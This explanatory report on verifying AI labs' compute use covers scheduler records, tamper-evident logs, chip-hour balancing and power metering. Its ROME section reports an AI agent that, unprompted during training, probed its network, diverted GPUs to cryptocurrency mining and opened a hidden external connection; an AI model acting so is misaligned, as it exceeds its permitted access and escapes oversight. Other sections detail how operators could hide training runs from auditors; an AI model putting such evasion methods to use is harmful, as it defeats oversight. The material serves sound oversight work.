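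All of this depends on the operator not knowing which chips the inspector will choose. If the operator gets the list of 300 chips a day early, it can move the hidden run to some of the other 9,700, and the inspector will find nothing. Partial knowledge also helps the operator. If inspectors always visit the same hall, the operator can keep bad chips out of that hall even when 1% of the chips across the whole cluster are bad.

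The operator should submit its inventory before the authority draws the sample, and the authority should make the draw on its own computer. The authority should keep a digital fingerprint of the inventory, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so that the operator can't quietly correct it afterwards. The operator should not move any servers until the inspection is over. The staff who open the doors will learn where the inspectors are going, so the inspectors should name each location only when they are ready to go there.

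## What job scheduler records show and what they miss

Once an inventory has listed a lab's chips, the authority has to find out what those chips were doing. The job scheduler's records are the best place to start because they cover most of the lab's activity. Before relying on them, the authority has to know which parts of a record the software fills in, which the user types, and which an administrator can change afterwards.

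### One job, from request to log line

Slurm is a free scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use. Suppose an engineer with the user name jlee wants to change the tone of a customer-service model, using the two-day fine-tune on 64 chips from the earlier example. She submits a training script to Slurm, requesting eight servers of eight chips each. She charges the job to the project account "support" and names it "eval-tone", which is left over from an older script.

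When eight servers are free, Slurm starts the script on them and records the start time. When the script ends two days later, Slurm records the end time and the exit code, which is normally zero if the script reported no error.

SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that displays these records, lists more than a hundred fields for each job. SchedMD is the company that develops Slurm. These are the fields that matter most to the authority:

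| Field | Entry for this job | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User | jlee | The login that submitted the job |
| Account | support | The engineer's request, or her default account |
| Job name | eval-tone | Free text from the engineer |
| Allocated resources | 8 servers, 64 GPUs | Slurm |
| Server list | gpu101 to gpu108 | Slurm |
| Start and end | 3 March 14:10, 5 March 14:10 | Slurm |
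| State and exit code | Completed, 0 | Slurm, using the code that the engineer's script returned |
| Comment | Blank | Free text, which the engineer can change later |

The authority can work out from this record that the job took 3,072 chip-hours, and it knows whom to ask about it. The job name is misleading, and the exit code doesn't help correct it, since an evaluation and a fine-tune both normally end with an exit code of zero.

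Some of these entries depend on how the operator has configured Slurm. Slurm lists GPUs among the allocated resources only if the operator has set it to track them. It can refuse a job whose user doesn't belong to the account named in the request, but this check is off by default, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. In the support thread *Can slurm accounts be used without slurm users* (2021), a SchedMD employee advised a customer to turn it on "so that usage doesn't get lost". Another setting stops Slurm from storing any job records. The authority should therefore have its own copy of the configuration file and be notified whenever the file changes.

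Slurm can also save each job's script, though again only if the operator turns this on. Anyone who opened the script for "eval-tone" would probably see that it starts a training program. The operator should enable this on any cluster where people train models. A saved script isn't conclusive, because it may only call another program, which someone can change later.

Kubernetes, the other scheduler mentioned earlier, was designed mainly to keep online services running and has no built-in database of finished jobs like Slurm's. While a job exists, Kubernetes stores its name, its status, the chips it requested and the servers it runs on. Once someone deletes the job, that information is lost unless other software has saved it. The name of the person who submitted the job appears only in a separate audit log that the operator has to switch on. A lab that uses Kubernetes can have records as good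 as Slurm's, but it has to set up the collection itself.

### Matching the records to the declared runs

The authority tries to assign every job in a given period to a declared run or another known use. The project account is the easiest thing to match. If the lab gives each declared run its own account, the chip-hours in that account should be close to the declared size, and an account full of large jobs with no declaration will stand out. However, the account only shows which project was charged for a job, and an engineer who belongs to two projects can charge a job to either.

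Next, the authority can sort the jobs by chip-hours and check that every job above the limit has a declaration. This check can miss jobs because Slurm, by default, shows an ordinary user only their own jobs, on one cluster, since midnight. The authority needs a login that can see everyone's jobs on every cluster, and it has to request the right dates.

Restarts can also make a run look smaller than it was. Slurm keeps a separate record of each attempt when it restarts an interrupted job, but according to SchedMD, its job listing shows only the latest attempt unless the user asks for duplicates. Meta reported one failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which used 147,000 chip-hours, would be interrupted about three times. If the failures were evenly spaced, the default listing would show only the last quarter of the run, about 37,000 chip-hours.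 That is well under the suggested limit of 100,000, even though nobody tried to hide the run.

Storage records can show what a job produced. An evaluation reads a model's weights and writes a small file of answers and scores. A fine-tune usually reads the same weights and writes a new set, which takes up far more space than the scores. For a model with a trillion weights, the new set is two terabytes. But some fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA, leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. The file they write may be less than a hundredth of the size of the model, so the authority can't rely on file size alone.

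Most teams also use an experiment tracker, a program that stores each training run's settings and plots its loss over time. The authority can compare the tracker's entries with the scheduler's by user and start time. A loss curve from a job called "eval" is a good reason to ask questions, and so is a large training job with no tracker entry. A missing entry proves little, though, because engineers choose whether to send results to the tracker, so a legitimate job may not have one.

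The most useful match is between a model and its parent. Each training job reads the weights of a parent model and writes those of a descendant. If the storage system logs which job read and wrote each file, the authority can draw a family tree linking each model to the job that made it, then add up the chip-hours along each branch, starting from the last model the lab declared. In the earlier example of R1's training split into two jobs of 73,500 chip-hours each, the second job would have to read the first one's last checkpoint, so the branch would add up to 147,000 chip-hours.

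For reinforcement learning, the tree also has to include the jobs that generated and scored the attempts, which means tracking data files as well as weights. A digital fingerprint of each weights file will identify an exact copy under a new name, but not a copy with even one weight changed. The storage log therefore has to record the copying.

### Where the records fall short

Labs often set chips aside for a team for weeks so that an important project doesn't have to queue. Slurm calls this a reservation, and it still records the separate jobs that run inside one. The records are much less informative when a single job holds the chips for the whole period and engineers log in and start whatever they like. Slurm divides a job into steps when people start programs through its own launch command, but it may record anything else under the job's general entry. Fifty experiments and one hidden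 training run could then appear as a single line in the log, with one name and one owner. The authority can reduce this problem by capping the length of such jobs on ordinary chips and asking each team that needs longer for a list of its experiments.

Scheduler records miss work run on machines outside the scheduler, such as test benches, small development clusters and servers that an administrator has taken out of service for repair. When an administrator removes a server, Slurm stores their name, the time and the reason, so the authority can compare these entries with the repair tickets. The authority should also check the scheduler's list of servers against the inventory, because any server on the inventory that no scheduler controls needs an explanation.

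A wrong project code is usually an accident. Someone moves to a new project, keeps using the old account, and the scheduler records a month of training as customer support. Turning on Slurm's account check stops people from charging projects they don't belong to, but they can still charge a job to the wrong one of their own projects.

Other gaps come from changes to the records after a job has run. Ordinary users can make only small changes, such as adding a comment to a finished job or, according to SchedMD's *Job Exit Codes*, editing a second, derived exit code that reflects their own opinion of whether the job worked. Administrators can overwrite the resources recorded for a finished job, using an option described in SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual page for the command that manages the database. The page warns that "the original value will be lost afterwards". An account coordinator,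 usually a project manager, can also reassign jobs from one account to another.

Routine maintenance can also remove chip-hours from the records. Sometimes a job ends but the database keeps listing it as running. Slurm's repair option for these orphaned jobs sets the end time to the latest of the times when the job was submitted, became eligible to run, and started. That is normally the start time, so the repaired record shows a duration of zero, even if the job ran on 500 chips for a week. An authority that adds up chip-hours should list every job with a suspiciously short duration and look for other evidence of how long it ran.

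Slurm can also delete old records on a schedule to keep the database manageable, and it saves copies only if the operator configures it to. If the database is unreachable for long enough, the queue of waiting records fills up and Slurm starts to drop some. Because records can go missing without anyone trying to hide them, it is harder for the authority to treat a missing record as evidence of concealment.

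### A training run that also mined cryptocurrency

In late 2025 a Chinese research team found that the servers on which it trained an AI agent called ROME were being misused. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* links the team to the retail company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's own paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts early one morning because the training servers were probing the internal network and sending traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

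The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system readings and its records of the reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised tasks by running code. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes when the agent was using its tools. The logs showed that the agent had started the commands itself, although none of its tasks required them. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and in one instance it had opened a hidden connection to a computer outside the cloud.

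Scheduler records would have been little help here because the servers belonged to a legitimate training project. The recorded user, account, chips and times could all have been correct while some of the chips did something else. ROME's training software also moves GPUs between generating attempts and updating weights as demand changes. A scheduler that gives all those GPUs to one job does not record these moves.

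The team's training curves gave no warning of the mining. The team solved the case because it also had records from a system that monitored the network, which it could match by time with its training records. The firewall flagged the mining because miners exchange data with machines outside the lab. An undeclared training run that kept its data and checkpoints inside the lab could avoid that kind of alert, so a firewall is a poor substitute for records of what the chips did. The team also did not report how many chips or hours were lost to mining, so it is impossible to say how small a diversion this method would catch.

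### Copies that the operator can't edit

The simplest protection against later changes is to send a copy of every record to storage that the authority runs and that accepts new entries but never alters or deletes old ones. Slurm could already supply these copies, since it can write each finished job's name, user, servers, times and exit status to a text file or pass them to a script. SchedMD considers this feature "probably redundant" at sites that already keep the full accounting database, but an authority needs the second set of records if it wants to compare the two. Because these records appear only when a job ends, the lab should also send a list of running jobs every hour or so. Otherwise the authority's copy would not show a three-month run until it ended.

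The authority's storage can also make tampering visible to anyone who checks it later. Each new entry includes a fingerprint that the software calculates from the entry itself and from the previous fingerprint:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), r(n))

Each scheduler record can be given a fingerprint, a short code computed from that record and the previous fingerprint. The function that computes the code is chosen so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. If someone changes record 500, fingerprint 500 changes, and so does every one after it. An auditor who wrote down the latest fingerprint on Friday can recalculate the chain on Monday and see whether anyone has edited the earlier records.

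This protects a record only after it arrives. If the engineer typed a false name, the authority will permanently store that false name. If an administrator stops the software from sending some records, the chain will still look intact. Slurm normally numbers jobs in order, so a missing number is worth investigating. If the software also sent a short message every few minutes, even when no job had started or ended, the authority would be able to tell when transmission had stopped.

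The people who run the scheduler should not also run the authority's copy of its records. Anyone with the Slurm rank called "operator" can change or remove anything in the accounting database and give others the same rank, so the number of people able to edit the records can grow without management's approval. The authority should regularly get a list of everyone with that power. It should also get Slurm's own list of changes to the database, although someone with direct control of the database server could presumably alter that list too.

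Finally, the authority can compare the log with a power meter that the operator doesn't control. Suppose the log shows eight servers as idle for two days, but their power meter reads close to 80 kilowatts, which is what they draw together at full load. Something ran on them that the scheduler didn't record. Slurm can store an energy figure for each job, but SchedMD warns that the figure is accurate only when the job had its servers to itself. The figure also comes from the operator's own software, so it can't replace a separate meter. A meter won't expose a false label, because a fine-tune logged as "eval-tone" draws power while the log shows the servers as busy.

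### Runs split across many jobs

When someone splits a run to stay under the limit, each job's record can still be true. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider how cloud companies could catch customers who do this to avoid a legal reporting threshold. They compare it to breaking up a bank transfer to get round money-laundering rules, and they describe three ways of doing it:

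- **Jobs in sequence.** Each job continues from the previous one's weights, possibly under another account or at another cloud company.
- **Jobs in parallel.** Several jobs train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates now and then.
- **Masking.** The customer makes training look like something else, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that it resembles a service answering users.

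Seferis and Fist's method has two steps. In the first, the cloud company sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If the customer declares a job as training, the company accepts that. Otherwise it compares three quantities with fixed thresholds: the most operations the chips could have done while the job ran, the operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job above all three thresholds is classed as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all of them as non-training. For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. The lower threshold allows for several smaller jobs adding up to a larger total.

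In the second step, the company takes all of one customer's suspicious jobs and looks at every period between the first and the last. It adds up the jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran side by side if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If a total or its rate per second exceeds the threshold, the company inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies record these quantities for every job, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They concede that this reporting exists only in part and needs political agreement. They also assume that a developer wants the finished model within about 18 months, so the method only has to make secret training take so long (three years or more) that the model is out of date when it is ready.

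Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they argue for this without testing the method on real or simulated job records. They note that public collections of cluster records don't represent the training of leading models. They argue that masking can only add activity, so the computation and data traffic of the real training remain and still exceed the thresholds. That holds as long as the training method stays the same. They cite experiments that cut communication between servers about 500-fold, though only with four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters. They think even a thousandfold cut would leave regular exchanges large enough to notice. They accept that the method fails if the jobs barely need to communicate, and that it doesn't cover cheap fine-tuning that removes a published model's safety training.

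The suggested thresholds would miss a run as large as DeepSeek-R1's. At peak speed, its 147,000 chip-hours come to about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is half the threshold for a single job and about 1/200 of 10^26. Doing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, roughly twice what R1's 512 chips could reach. The fast links between the servers might have put the jobs in the "potentially training" group, but their total would have been too small to prompt an inspection at the second step.

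A lab could lower the thresholds to its own limit, but the method would then raise an alarm almost every day. If half the chips on a 10,000-chip cluster are training, the total reaches 100,000 chip-hours in 20 hours. Seferis and Fist can treat false alarms as a minor burden because they expect to deal with only a few companies, but a safety authority would have to look through hundreds of legitimate jobs.

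In other ways, the task is much easier when one lab owns all the records. The authority doesn't need other companies to share data or have to protect a customer's privacy. It can therefore use records of which models were built from which to find the jobs that belong together, whereas a cloud company has to add up all the jobs that might. Parallel jobs that hardly communicate would still have to combine their results at some point, and the storage log would show one job reading several sets of weights. The assumption about time doesn't hold here, because a dangerous fine-tune may take two days and no delay would make it harmless.

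Slurm can also cap the total GPU time that all the jobs in an account use. A cap of 100,000 chip-hours is 6 million GPU-minutes. Splitting a run into smaller jobs within the account doesn't avoid the cap, though moving some of them to another account would. Slurm normally discounts past usage gradually so that busy teams aren't penalised for ever. If recorded usage halves every seven days, a team could keep 400 chips busy all year, using 3.5 million chip-hours, without reaching the cap. Slurm now has a setting that stops this discounting for chosen resources, but a periodic reset, if the operator uses one, still sets the count back to zero, and an administrator can also reset it by hand.

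Seferis and Fist assume that the cloud company keeping the records is a separate business from the customer who might be splitting a run, and has little reason to help the customer hide it. Inside a lab, the people who keep the records and the people who train the models may report to the same manager. If the lab rents its chips, the cloud company's usage records are more independent, though they won't describe the jobs.

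## Balancing chip-hours against declared runs

Once the authority has its own copy of the scheduler's records, it can add up the jobs and compare the total with everything the lab's chips could have done. Compute accounting comes down to one subtraction:

residual = available chip-hours − idle chip-hours − chip-hours explained by declared work

The available chip-hours are the number of chips on the inventory times the number of hours in the period. Subtracting the chip-hours that were idle or used for declared work leaves the residual. A chip is idle when it is waiting for a job or under repair. Declared work is everything the lab has explained to the authority, including evaluations and serving as well as training runs. If the residual is smaller than the smallest run that matters, and the other figures are right, no undeclared run of that size or larger took place in that period.

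If the authority takes the chip-hours for declared work straight from the scheduler, the balance will prove almost nothing. Every busy hour belongs to some job and every job has a label, so the residual will be close to zero whatever the lab has done. Suppose a declared run needs 8,000 chips and the operator gives it 9,000. The scheduler logs all 9,000 under the declared run, and the extra 1,000 can train something else. To catch this, the authority has to work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken without relying on the log. It can count the operations in the work and divide by the speed of the chips.

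### Operations needed and operations done

Training an ordinary language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 FLOP. The authority can read the weight and token counts from the run's settings and check them against the checkpoint and the training data. Models that use only some of their weights for each token need an adjusted FLOP count.

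The speed is harder to estimate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Labs commonly reach about 50% in training.

Utilisation also has two definitions. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the calculation requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeats. Most repeats come from training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all could fill the chip's memory, so the software often discards some and recalculates them. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so software that repeats the whole forward pass does about four units of work instead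 of three. A chip with an MFU of 40% would then have an HFU of about 53%.

### Three methods and how each can accuse an honest lab

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. Each requires a cautious assumption that leaves the lab little room to hide anything but can also make an honest lab look guilty.

The simplest method is to assume that the lab ran its declared work efficiently. The authority counts the active chip-hours, for example with an electricity meter on each server's supply, and compares them with this figure:

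chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The authority assumes a high peak speed and a high MFU, so that the declared work accounts for few hours. Otherwise a lab that worked faster than expected could use the time it saved for a hidden run. But if the authority assumes an MFU of 50% and the lab honestly achieves 35%, the lab will be unable to account for 30% of the hours it used. Short research jobs are especially likely to cause such a gap, since engineers seldom optimise an experiment that will run for a day. Chips that serve users may also run below full speed so that answers arrive quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority assume the MFU that good engineers reach in practice, and help the lab to reach it.

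A chip's peak speed depends on the number format used in training. According to Rahman's hardware figures, an H100 does about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. If an authority assumed 8-bit training at a lab that used 16 bits, it would account for only half the chip-hours the declared run used. It can avoid this by reading the training code.

The second method starts from the operations that the chips performed, which the authority estimates from readings such as power draw. It compares that total with:

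hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The ratio at the end sets how much repeated work the authority will accept. The most cautious value is 1, which allows no repetition. A lab that repeats every forward pass has a ratio of 4/3, so a quarter of its operations would look undeclared if the authority used 1. The authority could instead agree on a maximum ratio with the lab. Baker and colleagues warn that forbidding repetition would make training substantially less efficient. Serving has no backward pass, so its ratio is normally 1 and the method suits it better.

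Readings from a chip may also fit more than one kind of work. Suppose one server's readings fit either 100 units of training or 200 units of serving, and a second server's fit either 200 units of training or 100 of serving. If each server really did 200 units, the operator can hide half the work by claiming that the first did 100 units of training and the second did 100 of serving. Baker and colleagues would reject this pair of claims, because an honest lab could have done twice as much of each job by swapping them between the servers.

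The third method avoids estimating speed. The authority records the physical signature of each declared job, meaning its pattern of power use or data traffic over time, and then counts:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose signature matches a verified declared job

Any chip-hour that doesn't match a declared run counts as unexplained. Updating the software halfway through a run could change its signature and leave weeks of honest work unexplained. Conversely, an operator might be able to complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same signature, though Baker and colleagues leave open whether that is practical.

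Signatures can support the first method, because a software change that pushes the MFU above the authority's estimate may also change the signature. The first two methods don't combine well for training, because reaching the highest achievable MFU usually involves some repeated work, which the strictest version of the second method doesn't allow.

All three methods fail if the lab inflates its declared work. It could list the same job twice, declare calculations that appear in the code but never ran, or claim to have answered users with a large model when it could predict the answers with less compute. Baker and colleagues think the calculations that never ran are the hardest of these to detect. The authority therefore also needs proof that the declared work happened.

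### One month on 100,000 chips

A lab with 100,000 chips, ten times as many as in the earlier examples, has 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% of it, it does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 9.6% of the total, and a fine-tune of 10^23 FLOP needs about 69,000, or 0.1%.

Suppose 7.2 million chip-hours were idle and the declared work totals 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the first method's result changes when the authority's estimate of utilisation rises or falls by ten points.

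| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours for a 10^25 run | Chip-hours for a 10^23 fine-tune | Chip-hours for all declared work | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.3 million | 93,000 | 83.3 million | −18.5 million |
| 40% | 6.9 million | 69,000 | 62.5 million | 2.3 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 56,000 | 50.0 million | 14.8 million |

For the 10^25 run alone, a ten-point error in utilisation changes the estimate by between 1.4 and 2.3 million chip-hours, which is 20 to 33 times what the fine-tune needs. A one-point error, from 40% to 41%, changes it by 169,000, more than twice what the fine-tune needs. To notice the fine-tune, the authority would have to know the run's utilisation to within 0.4 of a point. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 language model, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. On a run of this size, that variation equals the chip-hours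 of one or two fine-tunes.

The errors grow when the authority balances the whole cluster. If the lab really achieved 40% utilisation and the authority assumed 50%, it would find 14.8 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for two more runs of 10^25 FLOP, even though the lab had hidden almost nothing. If the lab achieved 50% and the authority assumed 40%, it would find only 2.3 million unexplained. The lab would have had another 12.5 million chip-hours available for hidden work, which could supply more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation.

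A lab cannot use more chip-hours than it has, so the negative residual in the table means that average utilisation was at least 38.6%, if the declared work is genuine. However, the authority mostly needs an upper limit on utilisation, because a lab hides work by being more efficient than the authority thinks.

### Estimating a run's hours from inside the lab

Outside regulators have to accept much larger errors. In a chapter on verification, Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU ask a company for two estimates of a model's training compute, one based on the hardware it used and one based on the size of the model and its training data. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The study treats a gap of more than ten times as implausible and as evidence that the company broke the rules. An authority that tolerated a factor of two would let a lab hide an undeclared run as large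 as each declared one.

The same chapter considers how a regulator could show that no run is undeclared. The regulator would first find out who has access to large clusters, either by making cloud companies identify their biggest customers or by mapping clusters from public reports, mandatory disclosures and satellite images. It would then check that none of the companies with access had released a model in the EU without notifying the Commission. This approach does not cover the safety authority's task, because the authority already knows who owns the cluster, and a lab can train a model that it never releases.

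Erben and colleagues also suggest using a model's test scores to estimate how much pre-training it had. An authority could then question a declared model that performs much better than its declared compute would predict. This only works if the authority has the model to test, though, and a team hiding a run won't hand it over.

An authority inside the lab can calculate what each declared run implies about utilisation:

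implied MFU = declared model operations ÷ (logged chip-hours × peak operations per hour)

Suppose the scheduler shows 11.1 million chip-hours for a declared run of 10^25 FLOP, which implies an MFU of 25%. If similar runs at the same lab reach 40%, this one should have taken 6.9 million chip-hours, and the other 4.2 million could have been used for a hidden run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Bad configuration or faulty hardware may also explain the low MFU, so the authority would still have to find the cause.

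The authority can check how efficiently a declared run used its chips. The training logs normally show how long each step took, and the authority can run the declared code on the same kind of chip for an hour to measure its speed. If the code reaches 40% of the chip's peak speed in the test but reached only 25% during the run, the operator has to explain the difference. These checks are most practical for a few very large runs, because each one accounts for many chip-hours, and much less practical for hundreds of small experiments, each with its own code.

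A more ambitious remedy is to put a security processor next to every AI chip, inside a sealed case. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that such devices could show that nobody had ever trained a model above a given size on a particular set of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that similar devices could count a chip's operations directly, which would remove the need to guess at utilisation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain and that early versions may be less secure.

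### What nuclear inspectors do with missing material

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades. For each period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The missing amount is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because scales are imperfect and material collects in pipes. To test whether measurement error could explain it, inspectors combine the uncertainties of all the measurements into one standard deviation, σ, and investigate if the missing amount exceeds some multiple of it. If they set the alarm at 1.65σ, a plant that has lost nothing will trigger it about once in 20 balances, and a real loss of 3.3σ will trigger it 95% of the time.

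Material balance accounting works poorly at very large plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, it expects the balance to have a standard deviation, σ, of about 1% of the plutonium handled. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year, σ for the annual balance is 80 kilograms, and inspectors relying on the balance alone could reliably detect only losses of about 264 kilograms or more.

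Say the declared work on the 100,000 chips consists of 100 jobs of equal size, and the authority's estimate for each has an independent error of 5%. The errors partly cancel, so the error on the total is 0.5%, or about 310,000 chip-hours. The smallest run the authority could reliably detect is then about 1 million chip-hours, which is a seventh the size of the 10^25 run but 15 times the size of the fine-tune.

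If one mistake, such as a wrong peak speed, affects every job, the errors don't cancel. The error on the total is then 5%, and the smallest detectable run rises to about 10 million chip-hours, more than the 10^25 run needs. The authority should therefore check the figures that all its estimates share before it refines any single estimate.

Nuclear inspectors also divide a plant into areas and balance each one separately, and a lab can do the same with its halls. With ten halls of 10,000 chips and ten jobs in each, the smallest detectable run in any one hall falls to about 330,000 chip-hours. However, separate balances produce more false alarms. If each hall has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the monthly chance of at least one across the ten halls is 40%. An operator can also get around the separate balances by spreading the hidden run over all the halls.

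In some respects, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Once the chip inventory is accurate, the authority knows the available chip-hours almost exactly, whereas operators of plutonium plants have to measure both sides of their material balance. Baker and colleagues add that AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, while data and algorithms are easy to store and move.

Plutonium stays in the plant, so inspectors who doubt a figure can weigh the stock again, but chip-hours can't be measured after they have been used. If nobody metered a server last Tuesday, the authority can't go back and measure its use. The trained model remains, but a single person can copy it onto a drive.

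Unlike the mass of a plutonium sample, the work done in a chip-hour also depends on software that the operator controls. The operator can slow down a declared run and use the spare time for something else, and every meter will still be accurate. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium has been eight kilograms for decades, but the computation a lab needs for a given level of ability falls as training methods improve.

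### Whether scattered hours could form one run

Suppose the authority accepts the middle row of the table, with a residual of 2.3 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that could supply a run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It could also be the sum of thousands of short gaps and slow jobs, on chips in different halls at different times. A training run needs many chips working together, but that may not be enough reason to dismiss such scattered hours.

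Inside a lab, chip-hours that the declared runs don't account for could usually belong to a single training run, even if they are scattered across halls and over time. The halls of a training cluster often share a fast network, so chips in different halls can work on the same model. A job can also resume from its last checkpoint after a gap. Rahman cites newer training methods that cope with chips dropping out and with different types of chip in the same run. The authority should assume that all the unexplained chip-hours could belong to one run unless something physical prevents the chips from working together.

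Some of an undeclared run's chip-hours may not be in the residual. With a limit of 100,000 chip-hours, an operator could take 60,000 from the residual and 60,000 from chips missing from the inventory, and stay below the limit in each check. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

The physical barrier that Scher and Thiergart propose is the restriction mentioned earlier, a slow link between each group of 128 chips and everything else. They work out how slow the link would have to be, using Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights:

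1. At two bytes each, one full set of gradients takes up about 812 gigabytes. Meta's chips completed a training step roughly every 6.2 seconds, so a group that exchanged gradients after every step would need 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
2. A group that only serves the model has to move text, which takes about 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much.
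3. Groups can also train separate copies of the model, like the parallel jobs described earlier, and exchange compressed updates only now and then. Scher and Thiergart assume that groups exchange data 100 times less often and send 100 times less each time. Training then needs only 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times as much as serving.
4. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes. Serving still fits, and training would be about 100 times slower than the link it needs would allow.

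Under this limit, loading the model would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Someone could use those connections to combine the groups' training, but at Llama's pace each group would train alone for about 28,000 steps between connections, compared with at most 500 in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite. The limit might also have to be looser for models that handle images or video.

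Chips behind slow links can't easily join a large run, so the authority can leave out their hours when it checks whether the residual could contain one. It has to include those hours when it checks for small runs. One group of 128 chips has 92,000 chip-hours in a month, more than the 69,000 that the 10^23 fine-tune needs. The fine-tune would need the slow link only to load the model and copy out the result.

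Better methods have weakened restrictions of this kind, as Rahman's simulations show. He modelled a developer who hides small groups of chips, each equivalent to at most 16 H100s, and connects them over ordinary 100 Mbps internet lines. Within two years, 34 such groups could pass 10^25 FLOP using hardware that costs about $31 million. Training this way costs around three times as much as training in a single cluster, which would not stop a determined developer.

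Most of the loss occurs because the groups' copies of the model diverge as they train separately. Training is 37% as efficient with 34 groups as it would be in one cluster, and about 80% as efficient with two. The loss makes an undeclared run easier for the authority to detect because the run needs more chip-hours. On the 100,000-chip cluster, a run with 37% efficiency would need about 19 million chip-hours to match an ordinary run of 10^25 FLOP, over a quarter of the month's total. But an operator with access to the cluster's fast network would have no reason to accept the loss.

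The results depend heavily on link speed. At 10 megabits per second, Rahman's estimate of the hardware cost rises from $31 million to $2.8 billion, and he doesn't model the 1 megabit that Scher and Thiergart recommend. He expects bandwidth caps to fail mainly because nobody can stop a hidden site from buying a normal internet connection. That objection is weaker inside a data centre, where inspectors can see the cables and switches. Better compression is a more serious threat. Rahman reports a 2026 training run that shrank its updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, compared with the 100-fold that Scher and Thiergart assumed.

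His estimates for the largest runs are uncertain. The biggest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and he derived the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 model copies and 16 billion weights. The smaller cases need much less extrapolation and would also be the hardest to find by balancing chip-hours against declared runs. He estimates that 32 H100s in two groups could pass 10^24 FLOP within about two years.

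On the 100,000-chip cluster, those 32 chips would use 23,000 chip-hours a month, or 0.03% of the total. The authority could add up the monthly residuals to help catch slow runs, but the errors would add up as well. After 24 months the hidden run would have used about 550,000 chip-hours. With the 100-job error from earlier, the smallest run that the authority could reliably detect over the same period would be about 5 million chip-hours.

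## What power draw says about how much computation ran

To account for chip-hours, the authority has to know how fast the chips were working, and most of the evidence for that comes from the operator's software. Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter can provide evidence that doesn't depend on that software. The authority can clamp a meter around a power cable, seal it, and read it without going through any machine that the operator controls.

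Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring energy use to find unauthorised training runs, on the grounds that energy consumption and FLOP are directly related. They compare this to economists' use of energy figures to question China's reported growth. The authority could count operations by dividing total energy by the energy per operation if that figure were constant, but in practice it varies enormously.

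### What one operation costs

Multiplying two 16-bit numbers on a recent type of chip takes 0.21 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 1.31, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). Fetching data from memory can take far more energy than the arithmetic. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes only a tiny fraction of a processor's energy use to the arithmetic units, and most of the rest to moving data. In *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026), one GPU routine used between 12.8 and 17.0 joules on average without doing any floating-point operations.

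The amount of computation done per unit of energy also depends on how the operator schedules work. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an H100 processing 64 requests at once used 43 to 47 times less energy per token than one processing a single request, although the model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much an operator could hide behind this variation. They start from a simple model of a chip's power:

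power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power a chip draws whether or not it is computing, including leakage and cooling. The rest goes into switching transistors on and off. The switching energy per operation depends on how much circuitry each operation switches and on the square of the supply voltage. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock speed doubles both the switching power and the number of operations per second, so the energy per operation stays the same. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which raises that energy.

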